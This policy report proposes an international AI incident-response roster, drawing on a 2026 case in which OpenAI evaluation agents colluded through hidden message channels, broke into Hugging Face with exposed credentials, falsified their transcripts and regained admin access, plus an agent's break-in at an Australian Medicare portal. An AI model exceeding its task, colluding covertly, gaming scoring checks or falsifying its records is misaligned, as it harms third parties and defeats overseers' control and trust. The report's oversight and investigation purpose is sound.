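OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. Many of the test's tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages and began cooperating to get a passing score. They reached the internet, found login details that other people had exposed by accident, and used them against Hugging Face.

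The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the test; they advise that it can continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software store, replaces it and resumes testing |
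| 8 July | Agents find a new way to exchange messages |
| 11–12 July | Agents spread through parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert about activity on its own systems leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and begins containment |
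| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down the family of research models and locked their weights |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version; METR's investigators start work |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

Hugging Face handled the attack on its systems quickly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and hired outside forensic specialists. The company could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used.

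The two companies made the connection almost by accident. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that its investigators had found among the agents' files. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. A neutral specialist with both companies' records might have matched them sooner, though it's unclear when Hugging Face first saw that name.

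OpenAI was better placed than any outside expert to contain its agents. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. But they did not find the last known version of the research model still running until 29 July. A developer may not have a complete list of the copies of its models, so outside experts should ask how it compiled the list.

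Containment also failed twice because OpenAI hadn't removed the cause. Agents were exchanging messages again a day after testing resumed on 7 July. On 19 July, agents using a different model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containment from "threat neutralization" and argues that lifting containment before neutralizing the threat restores the earlier danger.

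### METR's investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned for two days. METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about US$400,000.

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. By the last visit they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

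They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. A few agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

The investigators also revised the likely motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* had summarised OpenAI's earlier account as a break-in to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked, because they expected it to detect cheating. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have got a passing score without attacking anyone. This affects the remedy, because better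 protection for the answers wouldn't have dealt with the impossible tasks or the agents' interest in the scoring.

METR also tested whether OpenAI had given it the right records. On the second visit, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace who had written them. Of the 15 related to Hugging Face, they could trace only three to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied a much larger set, and METR could find the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages. Experts on any roster could use this simple method to catch important records that a developer may have left out unintentionally.

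The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. They would have missed this, one of their main findings, if they had gone home after two days. At least 96 transcripts, more than 7%, contained false results. The falsifications METR found were small experiments and easy to recognise, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. Responders should compare an agent's transcript with records the agent couldn't change, such as the victim's logs.

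Some questions remained open because evidence was missing or damaged:

- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the computers that hosted it. METR thinks tampering is unlikely but can't exclude it.
- Resets of the test environment had erased parts of many transcripts, and individual actions had no recorded times. The investigators had to estimate the times from clues in the text.
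- They couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away from its own researchers too. Locking it was sensible containment, but it kept METR from testing what the agents would have done under other conditions.

METR and OpenAI agreed that the investigation would not cover how far the security breach went, whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigation also stopped at 13 July, before the agents' most serious attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's 37-page report covers the whole period, while METR's 91-page report mostly covers one week, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

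OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says the removals weren't important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. It acknowledges that it chose some of its wording partly by considering whether developers would invite investigators again. Some readers commenting on a copy posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, argued that an investigation on these terms doesn't deserve to be called independent. The terms were restrictive, but the investigators still published findings that were embarrassing for OpenAI, and they got more records by asking for them. The case supports giving a future roster longer visits and a wider remit.

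The work was digital, but the investigators analysed the records at OpenAI and edited their report elsewhere. While adding one detail off-site, they couldn't check which agent had assigned a task to another, so they could give only a likely answer. A secure remote connection would have let them check, if OpenAI had been willing to provide one.

### Incidents that take hours

One objection to an AI roster is that incidents can be over before a team arrives. The agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level control of several groups of servers in less than 13 hours, over a weekend. WHO's investigators hoped to reach an outbreak within 24 hours, which would have been too slow in this case.

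The objection is right about stopping an attack, because only people or automatic systems that already control the computers can react in time. It's less clear that Hugging Face could have stopped the agents if all of them had still been running. Many, including the main organisers, stopped running early on 12 July, more than a day before the company shut out the rest. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs, but doesn't know what it was.

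For accidental loss of control, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic "circuit-breakers", similar to the rules that halt trading when share prices fall sharply. Experts on a roster could help design and test these between emergencies. During an incident, they could advise whether it's safe to switch the system back on, which OpenAI did too early on 7 July.

The July incident also developed over a longer period than the 13 hours. OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to the test two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and found the takeover of the software store six days before the attack. A team that needed three days to assemble could have arrived in time to advise against resuming the test. But OpenAI had no reason to call one, because the leaders responsible for its incident response didn't yet understand how important the agents' messages were.

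So faster travel wouldn't have helped unless someone had recognised the problem. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. One possible threshold is an agent gaining administrator access that nobody intended it to have. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to call for help by 5 July.

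Investigation can wait a few days if the evidence is safe. METR started nine days after OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack, and its best findings came more than two weeks after that. A roster could have a small duty team that answers calls within an hour and advises on what to preserve. It could then take a week to assemble the investigators.

### AI tools and how far to trust them

AI tools can make the analysis much faster. Hugging Face used them to go through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack in hours, which it would have expected to take days. METR's investigators had far more material and say that without AI they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the same time.

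A rough calculation supports them. METR says many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If the average was two million, one person reading full-time would need about 70 years to finish all 1,300. OpenAI's models could in principle process the same text in less than seven minutes at the highest speed the company allowed the investigators.

This help is expensive. Three people used the US$400,000 of free model access in six days of work, and that amount is almost a third of the estimated yearly salary cost of all GOARN's experts. A roster needs its own computing budget, or its responders will depend on the company they are investigating.

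Security filters can also keep responders from using the best models. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their filters blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. METR had a similar problem until OpenAI turned the filters off for the investigators. The duty team should therefore arrange unfiltered access with several developers in advance and keep a downloadable model ready.

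The harder problem is the reliability of AI tools. METR's tools produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check. One tool left out a large amount of data from a draft chart. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. A search for tampering missed at least one agent that the investigators knew had falsified its record, so the count of 96 transcripts with tampering is probably too low.

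The tools also tended to accept an agent's own account of what it was doing. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description. The AI that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI to review it, that AI suggested the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the change.

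Nearly all of this analysis came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. METR noticed no deliberate lies from the model but isn't confident that it would have caught them. Responders should use at least one model from a different developer and compare the results. They could also add examples with known answers to the records and count how many the tools find. They should read a random sample of the records themselves, not just the passages the tools select.

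CoSAI adds that attackers can target the analysis tools. An agent that expects an AI to read its logs might leave misleading text in them. CoSAI recommends running such tools in an isolated environment. This would limit the damage if a tool followed hidden instructions, but it wouldn't make the tool's conclusions more accurate.

With these precautions, AI tools are good enough to find leads, build a timeline and suggest which systems to check first. A person still needs to read the original record behind any claim that could lead to a lawsuit or a diplomatic protest.

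### What the frameworks prescribe, and what July tested

CoSAI, Gruetzemacher and RAND offer plans but do not report on any exercises. CoSAI wants organisations to hold discussion-based exercises every quarter and practical drills in log analysis, containment and recovery. Somani and colleagues recommend regular training in escalation for developers. The best test of this advice so far is the July incident, although it was a real emergency rather than a planned test of a framework.

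| Advice | What happened in July and August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copy evidence before containment (CoSAI) | OpenAI kept the storage of the software store it took offline on 5 July, but later records had gaps |
| Remove the threat before lifting containment (Gruetzemacher) | OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day |
| Set clear rules for escalation (RAND) | On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue |
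| Isolate the system and disable its tools (CoSAI) | OpenAI stopped the test, cut network access and locked the weights, but missed one version until 29 July |
| Review the incident within one or two weeks of resolving it (CoSAI) | OpenAI's report came 32 days after it had stopped all work with the research model |
| Shut down networks or power supplies in extreme cases (Gruetzemacher) | The incident came nowhere near this level |

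CoSAI's deadline for a review is probably too short for an incident on this scale. If METR had reported after two weeks, its report would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity. A preliminary report at two weeks and a fuller one later would be more realistic.

The strongest measures Gruetzemacher proposes are the furthest from being tested. He sorts responses into three classes by severity. The lowest includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The middle extends to shutting down networks and denying an AI system computing power. The highest includes cutting electricity and industrial production, despite catastrophic side effects, to prevent something even worse. His framework is for extreme cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly, and he leaves aside how to detect and verify them. A government would want overwhelming evidence before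 it cut off the power, so technical responders would have to supply that verification. Small exercises could at least show how long it takes to isolate one data centre and what fails when it goes offline.

CoSAI's advice is more useful for ordinary incidents, especially at organisations that use AI systems built by others. CoSAI recommends recording the instructions given to a model, its outputs, its exact version and every outside tool it uses. If a ministry keeps these records, responders can examine them while negotiating with a foreign developer.

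### Stolen model weights

CoSAI lists model theft among the incidents organisations should prepare for, but none of its six sample playbooks covers it. Responding to model theft involves the same tasks as responding to a misbehaving agent, but with different priorities.

When model weights are stolen, responders first need to preserve network and access logs and work out which files the thief copied. An incomplete copy may be useless, and so may an encrypted one without the key. The developer knows which versions of the model existed and where they were stored. A national cyber team is better at tracing the intruder, and it can work with the police and foreign counterparts. AI specialists would add little at this stage unless the evidence suggests that an AI agent took the weights.

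Containment is much harder after a model is stolen than it was in July. OpenAI needed nine days to find the last known running version of a model on computers it controlled. A thief can make copies on computers that nobody else knows about, and locking the developer's own copies doesn't affect those. A large model needs many specialised chips to serve a lot of users, so data-centre operators might notice one running. They are less likely to notice a small model, or a thief who needs only a few answers a day.

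Outside AI specialists could help most by testing a copy of the stolen model under secure conditions to see what it can do without the developer's safeguards. If it's unusually good at attacking industrial control systems, for example, the government can warn power and water companies first. The specialists could also compare a suspicious new model with the stolen one, although a thief might have disguised the resemblance. Spending days on these tests would do little harm, since the thief may have the model for years.

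After a model is stolen, there may be no service to restore, because the developer still has its own copy and customers may notice nothing. The final report should focus on how the theft happened. Experience of investigating break-ins and dishonest employees would be much more useful for this than expertise like METR's in how models behave.

### Misuse of a widely available model

If someone misuses a model through the developer's own service, the developer can usually close the account and preserve the conversations. The police or a national cyber team should lead the investigation. Outside AI specialists can help judge how much the model contributed to the attack. They might give it the same requests several times and compare the answers with what a person could find through an ordinary search. A government should know whether the criminal could have carried out the attack without the model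 before blaming the model for it.

Openly released models are different because anyone can download the weights and run them privately. Hugging Face investigated the attack by running GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so no provider could block the analysis and it didn't have to send the stolen credentials outside its systems. Criminals can also run a downloaded model without a provider blocking or seeing what they do.

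No operator can switch off every copy of such a model. A hosting site can remove the files and prevent some new downloads, but the copies people already have will keep working. Somani and colleagues note that monitoring is also difficult because users can change the model with little oversight. Any logs are probably on the offender's computer, and responders can't read them until the police seize it.

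The behaviour is easier to reproduce, though, because outside experts can download the model and start testing the same day without asking permission. If the offender has modified the model, they may be able to reproduce the behaviour only approximately. Still, this is more than METR could do in July, when OpenAI had closed off access to its research model.

Nobody can withdraw an open model once others have copies, so responders have to contain the incident by protecting the likely targets. Suppose criminals use such a model to find a weakness in software that runs water-treatment plants. The software's maker has to fix it, and national cyber teams have to find the plants that use it and persuade their operators to install the fix. If the misuse involves a disease, the country needs epidemiologists and laboratories, and might ask GOARN for them. An AI specialist might spend two days working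 out whether the model could find similar weaknesses in other water-treatment software, while the cyber teams spend two months getting operators to install the fix.

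## How an AI response team would get access to evidence

An affected government can give a visiting team access to the damaged computers, but these usually show only what the AI system did there. To find out why it did so, whether it attacked anyone else and whether it might do it again, the team needs access to the developer's logs, model and staff, which may be under another country's law.

The affected state and the developer can each open their own records to the team. The developer can usually share ordinary logs without asking its home state, but it may need that state's permission to share a model's weights if secrecy rules or export controls cover them. The home state matters most if the developer refuses, because normally only that state's authorities and courts can force the developer to hand anything over.

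Air accident investigators have a similar problem when an aircraft designed in one country crashes in another. Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the country where the crash happened leads the investigation. The countries of design and manufacture can each send a representative, and every state must provide relevant information on request. AI has no such treaty, so each investigation would have to begin with negotiations.

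### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave parliament in November. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent ran on an internal model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it found a way to run commands on the Medicare site's server without an account or password.

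OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct effects "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

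Most of the dates below come from the documents given to parliament.

| Date (2026, Australian time) | OpenAI | Australian government |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Its agent breaks into the portal | Notices nothing |
| By 12 August | Its security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing old test and training runs | Still unaware |
| 10 September | Emails an address for tips from the public; offers a briefing and "supporting evidence" | The email goes unnoticed |
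| 11 September | | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email in a daily check |
| 14 September | | They begin testing whether the weakness is real |
| 15 September | | They confirm it |
| 19 September | | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute have heard |
| 23–24 September | | Albanese reveals the breach at the UN; the government announces a review |
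| 6 October | An executive apologises to a parliamentary inquiry | |

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach for up to 54 of those days, and then knew for at least 29 days without telling the government. The news took another nine days to get through the government. A law requiring developers to report immediately would therefore have removed only about a third of the delay. To remove the rest, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents better, and Australian officials would have had to recognise what they had received.

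OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting the breach. He now thinks it is "better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said at the same hearing that his company would have reported such a breach "within a matter of days or sooner" (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Saying this carried no risk for Orr, since Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems.

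The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), criticises both when and how OpenAI disclosed the incident. It also finds that the government had designed its procedures for malicious cyberattacks, and that officials were unsure whether this incident was something new. That probably helps explain why the AI Safety Institute, the body with the most relevant expertise, was among the last to hear about it.

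Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. The government had held any traces on the Medicare server since June, but nobody knew to look for them. A team that deploys only when the affected state requests help could not have done anything during that time.

### What help Australia could have asked for

Australia didn't need foreign experts to repair the portal. Services Australia confirmed the weakness within five days of the email and was already strengthening its systems. A country without capable cyber agencies might have needed a visiting forensic team for this step too.

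Australia could have asked OpenAI for the agent's full transcript, its instructions and the exact time of each command. Services Australia could then have compared these with its own server logs. A command that appeared in only one set of records would have meant that the other set was incomplete.

It also needed a list of every other Australian system that OpenAI's agents had entered, which only OpenAI could compile. In late September, Stanciuc (2026) reported four agencies in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. A week later, Information Age reported at least five federal and state websites. The two numbers may differ because they were counted differently, but a government in this position should ask how the developer searched and which records it hasn't examined yet.

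Outside AI specialists could have checked OpenAI's assurance that it had found no sign of access to personal data. METR's experience with the Hugging Face records suggests that a developer's first set of transcripts may be incomplete even when the developer cooperates. The specialists would have needed OpenAI's permission and probably a long visit.

The US government's AI institute has tested OpenAI's models and might have been able to explain how such agents behave, if its agreement with the company allowed that. If OpenAI had refused to cooperate, Australia could have asked the US government for evidence under the two countries' mutual assistance treaty, but that treaty is for criminal cases, and requests often take months.

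Australia kept the review within its own government. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* name the national cyber coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia as the department's partners. This was reasonable for a minor breach, but the government had to rely on OpenAI's account of anything its own logs couldn't show.

### Terms to settle before an incident

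The developer, the likely affected states and the home state could agree on a standard set of terms in advance. The first term would set the scope of the investigation. An investigation limited to the Medicare portal might have missed the agent's earlier attempt on another health agency. A better term would let the team investigate everything the agent and any related runs did, and would name a person to settle disputes over what is related.

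The team would usually have to examine the records on the developer's own computers. Information Age reported that, the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for signs of similar incidents, using around 7,000 specialised chips at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. Copying that much data over a dedicated ten-gigabit connection would take about 15 months. The terms should therefore give investigators a read-only connection and enough computing power to run their own searches, and require the developer to promise not to delete anything during the investigation. The developer could log the searches to detect theft, but its lawyers shouldn't see the log until the investigation ends, because they could use it to work out what the team suspects.

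Trade secrets are easier to protect if the weights never leave the developer. Investigators can send test inputs to the model and take away only the results. The developer could also redact details of its training methods, as long as it marks each redaction and lets an independent person check that the redacted passage is a trade secret. No investigator should work for a competitor.

Both sides may hold personal data, such as patients' records on a hospital's server or customers' conversations in a developer's logs. Internal tests like the one that led to the Medicare breach probably involve few customers, but an investigation of someone misusing a public chatbot would have to examine what that person typed. The terms should specify who removes data about people unrelated to the incident, and in which country investigators may view the rest. European law, for example, restricts transfers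 of personal data to countries with weaker protection.

Export controls can apply even if nothing crosses a border. The United States treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, so an Australian investigator might need a licence to see it in San Francisco. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule controlling exports of the most capable closed models' weights. It dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply, but a similar rule could return. An exemption for AI incident response would have a precedent. In 2017 the states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to exempt some hacking-related technology that people exchange while responding to cyber incidents.

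Liability rules modelled on the 1986 Assistance Convention would protect the team from claims in the country it is helping, but not if an investigator accidentally leaked a valuable secret and the developer sued in its own country. The developer would have to give up such claims in advance, except for deliberate misconduct, or the roster would need insurance. Insurers may be unwilling to cover the full value of a leading model, so a cap on damages seems more realistic.

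The terms on publication should set a deadline and let the developer correct factual errors and remove secrets, but not change conclusions. The affected state may also want secrecy. Australia released its review's 18 recommendations on 10 November but not its findings, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

### Investigators as witnesses

People who want to sue or prosecute a developer would want testimony from anyone who has read its internal records. After the Medicare breach, several Australian experts called for OpenAI to be prosecuted. The government is considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. If a developer expects investigators to testify against it, its lawyers will advise it to show them as little as possible.

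A private agreement can't fully solve this problem, because a court may order investigators to give evidence regardless of what they have promised. Protection has to come from legislation or from immunities like those of UN staff. American law on air accidents provides a model by barring the use of the safety board's reports in lawsuits for damages.

The protection should cover the team's notes, interviews and opinions, but not the developer's original records, which police and claimants could still seek through the courts. If those records were protected too, a company could invite investigators in order to shield damaging evidence.

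Australia's review recommends exploring protection for AI developers "analogous to existing Limited Use protections", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Under the existing rules, cyber agencies that receive a company's voluntary report generally can't pass it on for use against that company, though regulators can still use their own powers to get the same facts. These rules mainly protect victims of attacks. A developer reporting its own agent is closer to being the attacker, so the public may be less willing to see it protected in the same way.

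### What existing reporting laws can supply

A regulator that already holds a developer's report could share it with the affected state without a new negotiation with the company. The EU's AI Act allows this under some conditions. California's SB 53 is much less useful to a foreign government.

| Law | Who receives reports | What the regulator gets | Can it share them abroad? | Would it have covered the Medicare breach? |
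|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Information on serious incidents and corrective measures; the Commission can also demand documents and test models | Yes, with foreign regulators that have a suitable confidentiality arrangement | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A short description of a critical safety incident | The law names state bodies and the US federal government, but no foreign ones | Probably not |
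| Australia's planned law | A new AI safety regulator | Rapid notification and independent checks of models, with details undecided | Undecided | Unclear |

The AI Act's reporting rules in the table apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and request access for them, and these powers are more valuable to an investigator than the initial report. Australia would benefit only if it had a confidentiality arrangement with the EU and the incident involved a model that the Act covers. OpenAI hadn't released the model that entered the Medicare portal, and nobody was hurt.

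Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report most critical incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report contains the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use of the model. An affected state could learn from the report that something had happened, if the federal government passed it on, but an investigator would learn little about the cause. The law also exempts these reports from public records requests.

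Gomez and colleagues found one trigger in SB 53 that doesn't require confirmed harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. Nothing in the public accounts of the Medicare breach clearly fits this trigger. Neither regulator is likely to have a report to share for a breach like this one.

Australia plans to legislate in 2027 to let its new regulator penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or don't report incidents quickly. According to Bot Mutiny, Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws. Even a clear law would be hard to enforce against a company whose records and staff are abroad. PM&C's review suggests encouraging leading AI companies to set up research and safety work in Australia, partly to gain more leverage over them. This might work for a rich country that the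 companies want to invest in, but most countries have less to offer.

### Which incidents need help from abroad

Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria, applied in order, for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. The table's third and fourth columns are a judgement about how the criteria would apply to the Medicare breach.

| Criterion | Question | Medicare breach | Who could tell first? |
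|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did an AI system help cause the incident? | Yes | OpenAI |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this type of case, such as military use? | No | OpenAI |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal weights, or did the developer lose control? | Arguable | OpenAI |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a cause with earlier incidents? | Probably, with the break-in at Hugging Face among others | OpenAI |
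| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic? | Minor | Australia, once it knew where to look |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require international coordination? | Partly, since the agent and the portal were under different countries' control | Both |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | No | Australia |
| 8. Near miss | Did it reveal a flaw that could affect other systems or countries? | Yes | OpenAI |

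An incident that meets the third criterion goes straight to international escalation, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. The other main route requires severe harm that spreads across borders. Near misses lead only to an alert.

The Medicare breach would have merited at least an alert. Whether it merited escalation depends on the meaning of "loss of developer control". OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agent at any time, but it didn't know that it needed to. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that counts, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their method involves such judgement calls. A roster would need a definition with worked examples, agreed before an emergency.

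The pattern criterion could also raise the result. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of security incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. Each incident may be minor, but together they could justify escalation if they share a cause and do enough harm in total. At first, only OpenAI could group them, because each organisation saw only what happened on its own systems.

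For most types of AI incident, developers see the early signs but have the least incentive to report them, while the people who could judge the harm don't know that anything has happened. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and regard it as an argument for mandatory reporting.

Two test cases show how much access can vary. When a Chinese-linked group used an Anthropic coding tool for espionage in several countries, Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign, so investigators knew which company had the records. In the other case, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Nobody identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, so an investigator wouldn't have known whom to ask for access.

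Some harms have no single event that would prompt a call for a team. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues propose setting a normal rate for such harms and escalating when it changes abnormally. That requires several companies to report figures regularly, using the same definitions. Gomez and Machado add that spotting patterns across companies depends on data-sharing agreements. Experts from a roster could help analyse an unexplained increase, but sending them in afterwards can't replace regular reporting.

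The criteria work only if whoever applies them has the relevant data. The people who run a roster should therefore accept alerts from developers, regulators and independent researchers as well as affected states. They could then tell the affected government and offer help, much as WHO contacts a health ministry about an unofficial report of an outbreak.

### Whether consent is enough

Supporters of voluntary access can point to the Medicare case. OpenAI disclosed a breach that Australia had not noticed and might never have found, although no law clearly required disclosure. The company's first email offered a briefing and evidence. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Albanese said the company had been constructive and open since the breach became public. PM&C's review also describes its later engagement as constructive.

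Frankness is difficult to enforce. A company can comply with a demand for documents by handing over millions of pages without pointing out the important ones. Its engineers may explain far more in an informal conversation than in an interview with lawyers present. PM&C's review therefore calls for close cooperation with industry to remain central to Australia's approach, backed by requirements for prompt and detailed reporting.

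The case also gives critics of voluntary access plenty of evidence. OpenAI chose when to report, whom to tell and what to include, and it took at least 29 days to email a public inbox. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it should have handled its response better. But that apology came after Albanese revealed the breach at the UN, so it is hard to say how much of the company's later openness was voluntary.

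OpenAI also risked fairly little by cooperating because the harm was small. Suppose a model had contributed to several deaths and the developer faced a US$500 million lawsuit. If opening its records raised the chance of losing by one percentage point, the expected cost of doing so would be US$5 million. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is US$1 million per violation. A company that considered only the money would rather pay the fine, so protection for investigators may matter as much as tougher penalties. A developer might still cooperate to protect its reputation and keep governments' goodwill.

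The problem is worse if the developer's home state and the affected state are rivals. Each might suspect the other of using an investigation to steal technology or find weaknesses. In 2003, China kept WHO's experts waiting when they wanted information about SARS. A government would probably guard the weights of its best AI models more closely than information about a disease, particularly if its armed forces used them.

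As critics argue, voluntary access will probably fail in the most serious cases. This justifies making some duties compulsory, but not turning the response team into an enforcement agency. Laws could require developers to notify affected states, preserve their records and name someone who can answer questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. The visiting team could then negotiate deeper access under the agreed terms, with its notes protected from use in court. If the developer refused, the team would pass the matter to the home state's regulator, which could choose to use its own powers.

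When both the developer and its home state refuse access, the team can still work with the affected state's evidence. It can study server logs and recover files the agent left behind, and it can also test similar publicly available models. Hugging Face made considerable progress this way in July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. An affected state should therefore keep its own detailed logs, since these may be the only records it can share without anyone else's permission.

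## Who could run and staff an AI roster

An AI roster needs someone to keep the list of experts, answer calls, hold agreements with developers and arrange travel. WHO does this work for GOARN, but no organisation does it for AI. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AI also has no standing technical capacity to diagnose and contain harm.

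The plausible hosts are the international network of AI institutes, a UN office, national cyber response teams and their association, or an independent non-profit. Governments could also do without a host and find help case by case.

### What others have proposed

Most published proposals concern notification or technical standards. None appears to name GOARN as a model or describe in detail how a deployable AI team would operate.

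The Chatham House report comes closest, with allied rapid-response teams that would both advise and take part in operations. In it, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) call on governments to give AI institutes formal, funded mandates for crisis response. For countries with less capacity, they suggest regional crisis hubs and shared forensic facilities. But they don't say how many experts the teams would need, who would pay them or how a country would request one.

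Just Security also proposes building on the institutes and including China in their 24-to-48-hour exchange of incident data. The exchange is mainly for notification, but the data could help a response team start work sooner.

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which 420 scientists signed in October, calls for an international body to set best practice for containing AI models and keep a record of containment failures. The record would help train responders, but the letter doesn't propose a response team.

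The US government has gone further, though only for its own needs. In June 2026, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) ordered officials to begin setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government within 120 days, which would be by 3 October. The memorandum doesn't set out the reserve's size, pay or conflict-of-interest rules. It also defines AI incident response in terms of AI systems that perform worse than intended or lose data. It's unclear whether that would cover a case like the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, where the AI agent was performing well.

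### The AI institutes' network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members changed the name at a meeting in San Diego, where the UK became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

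This network is the best candidate to host a roster. Its members employ people who test advanced models, and some members have agreements with the developers. GOARN could start quickly partly because its founders had already worked together, and the institutes have similarly run joint tests since 2024.

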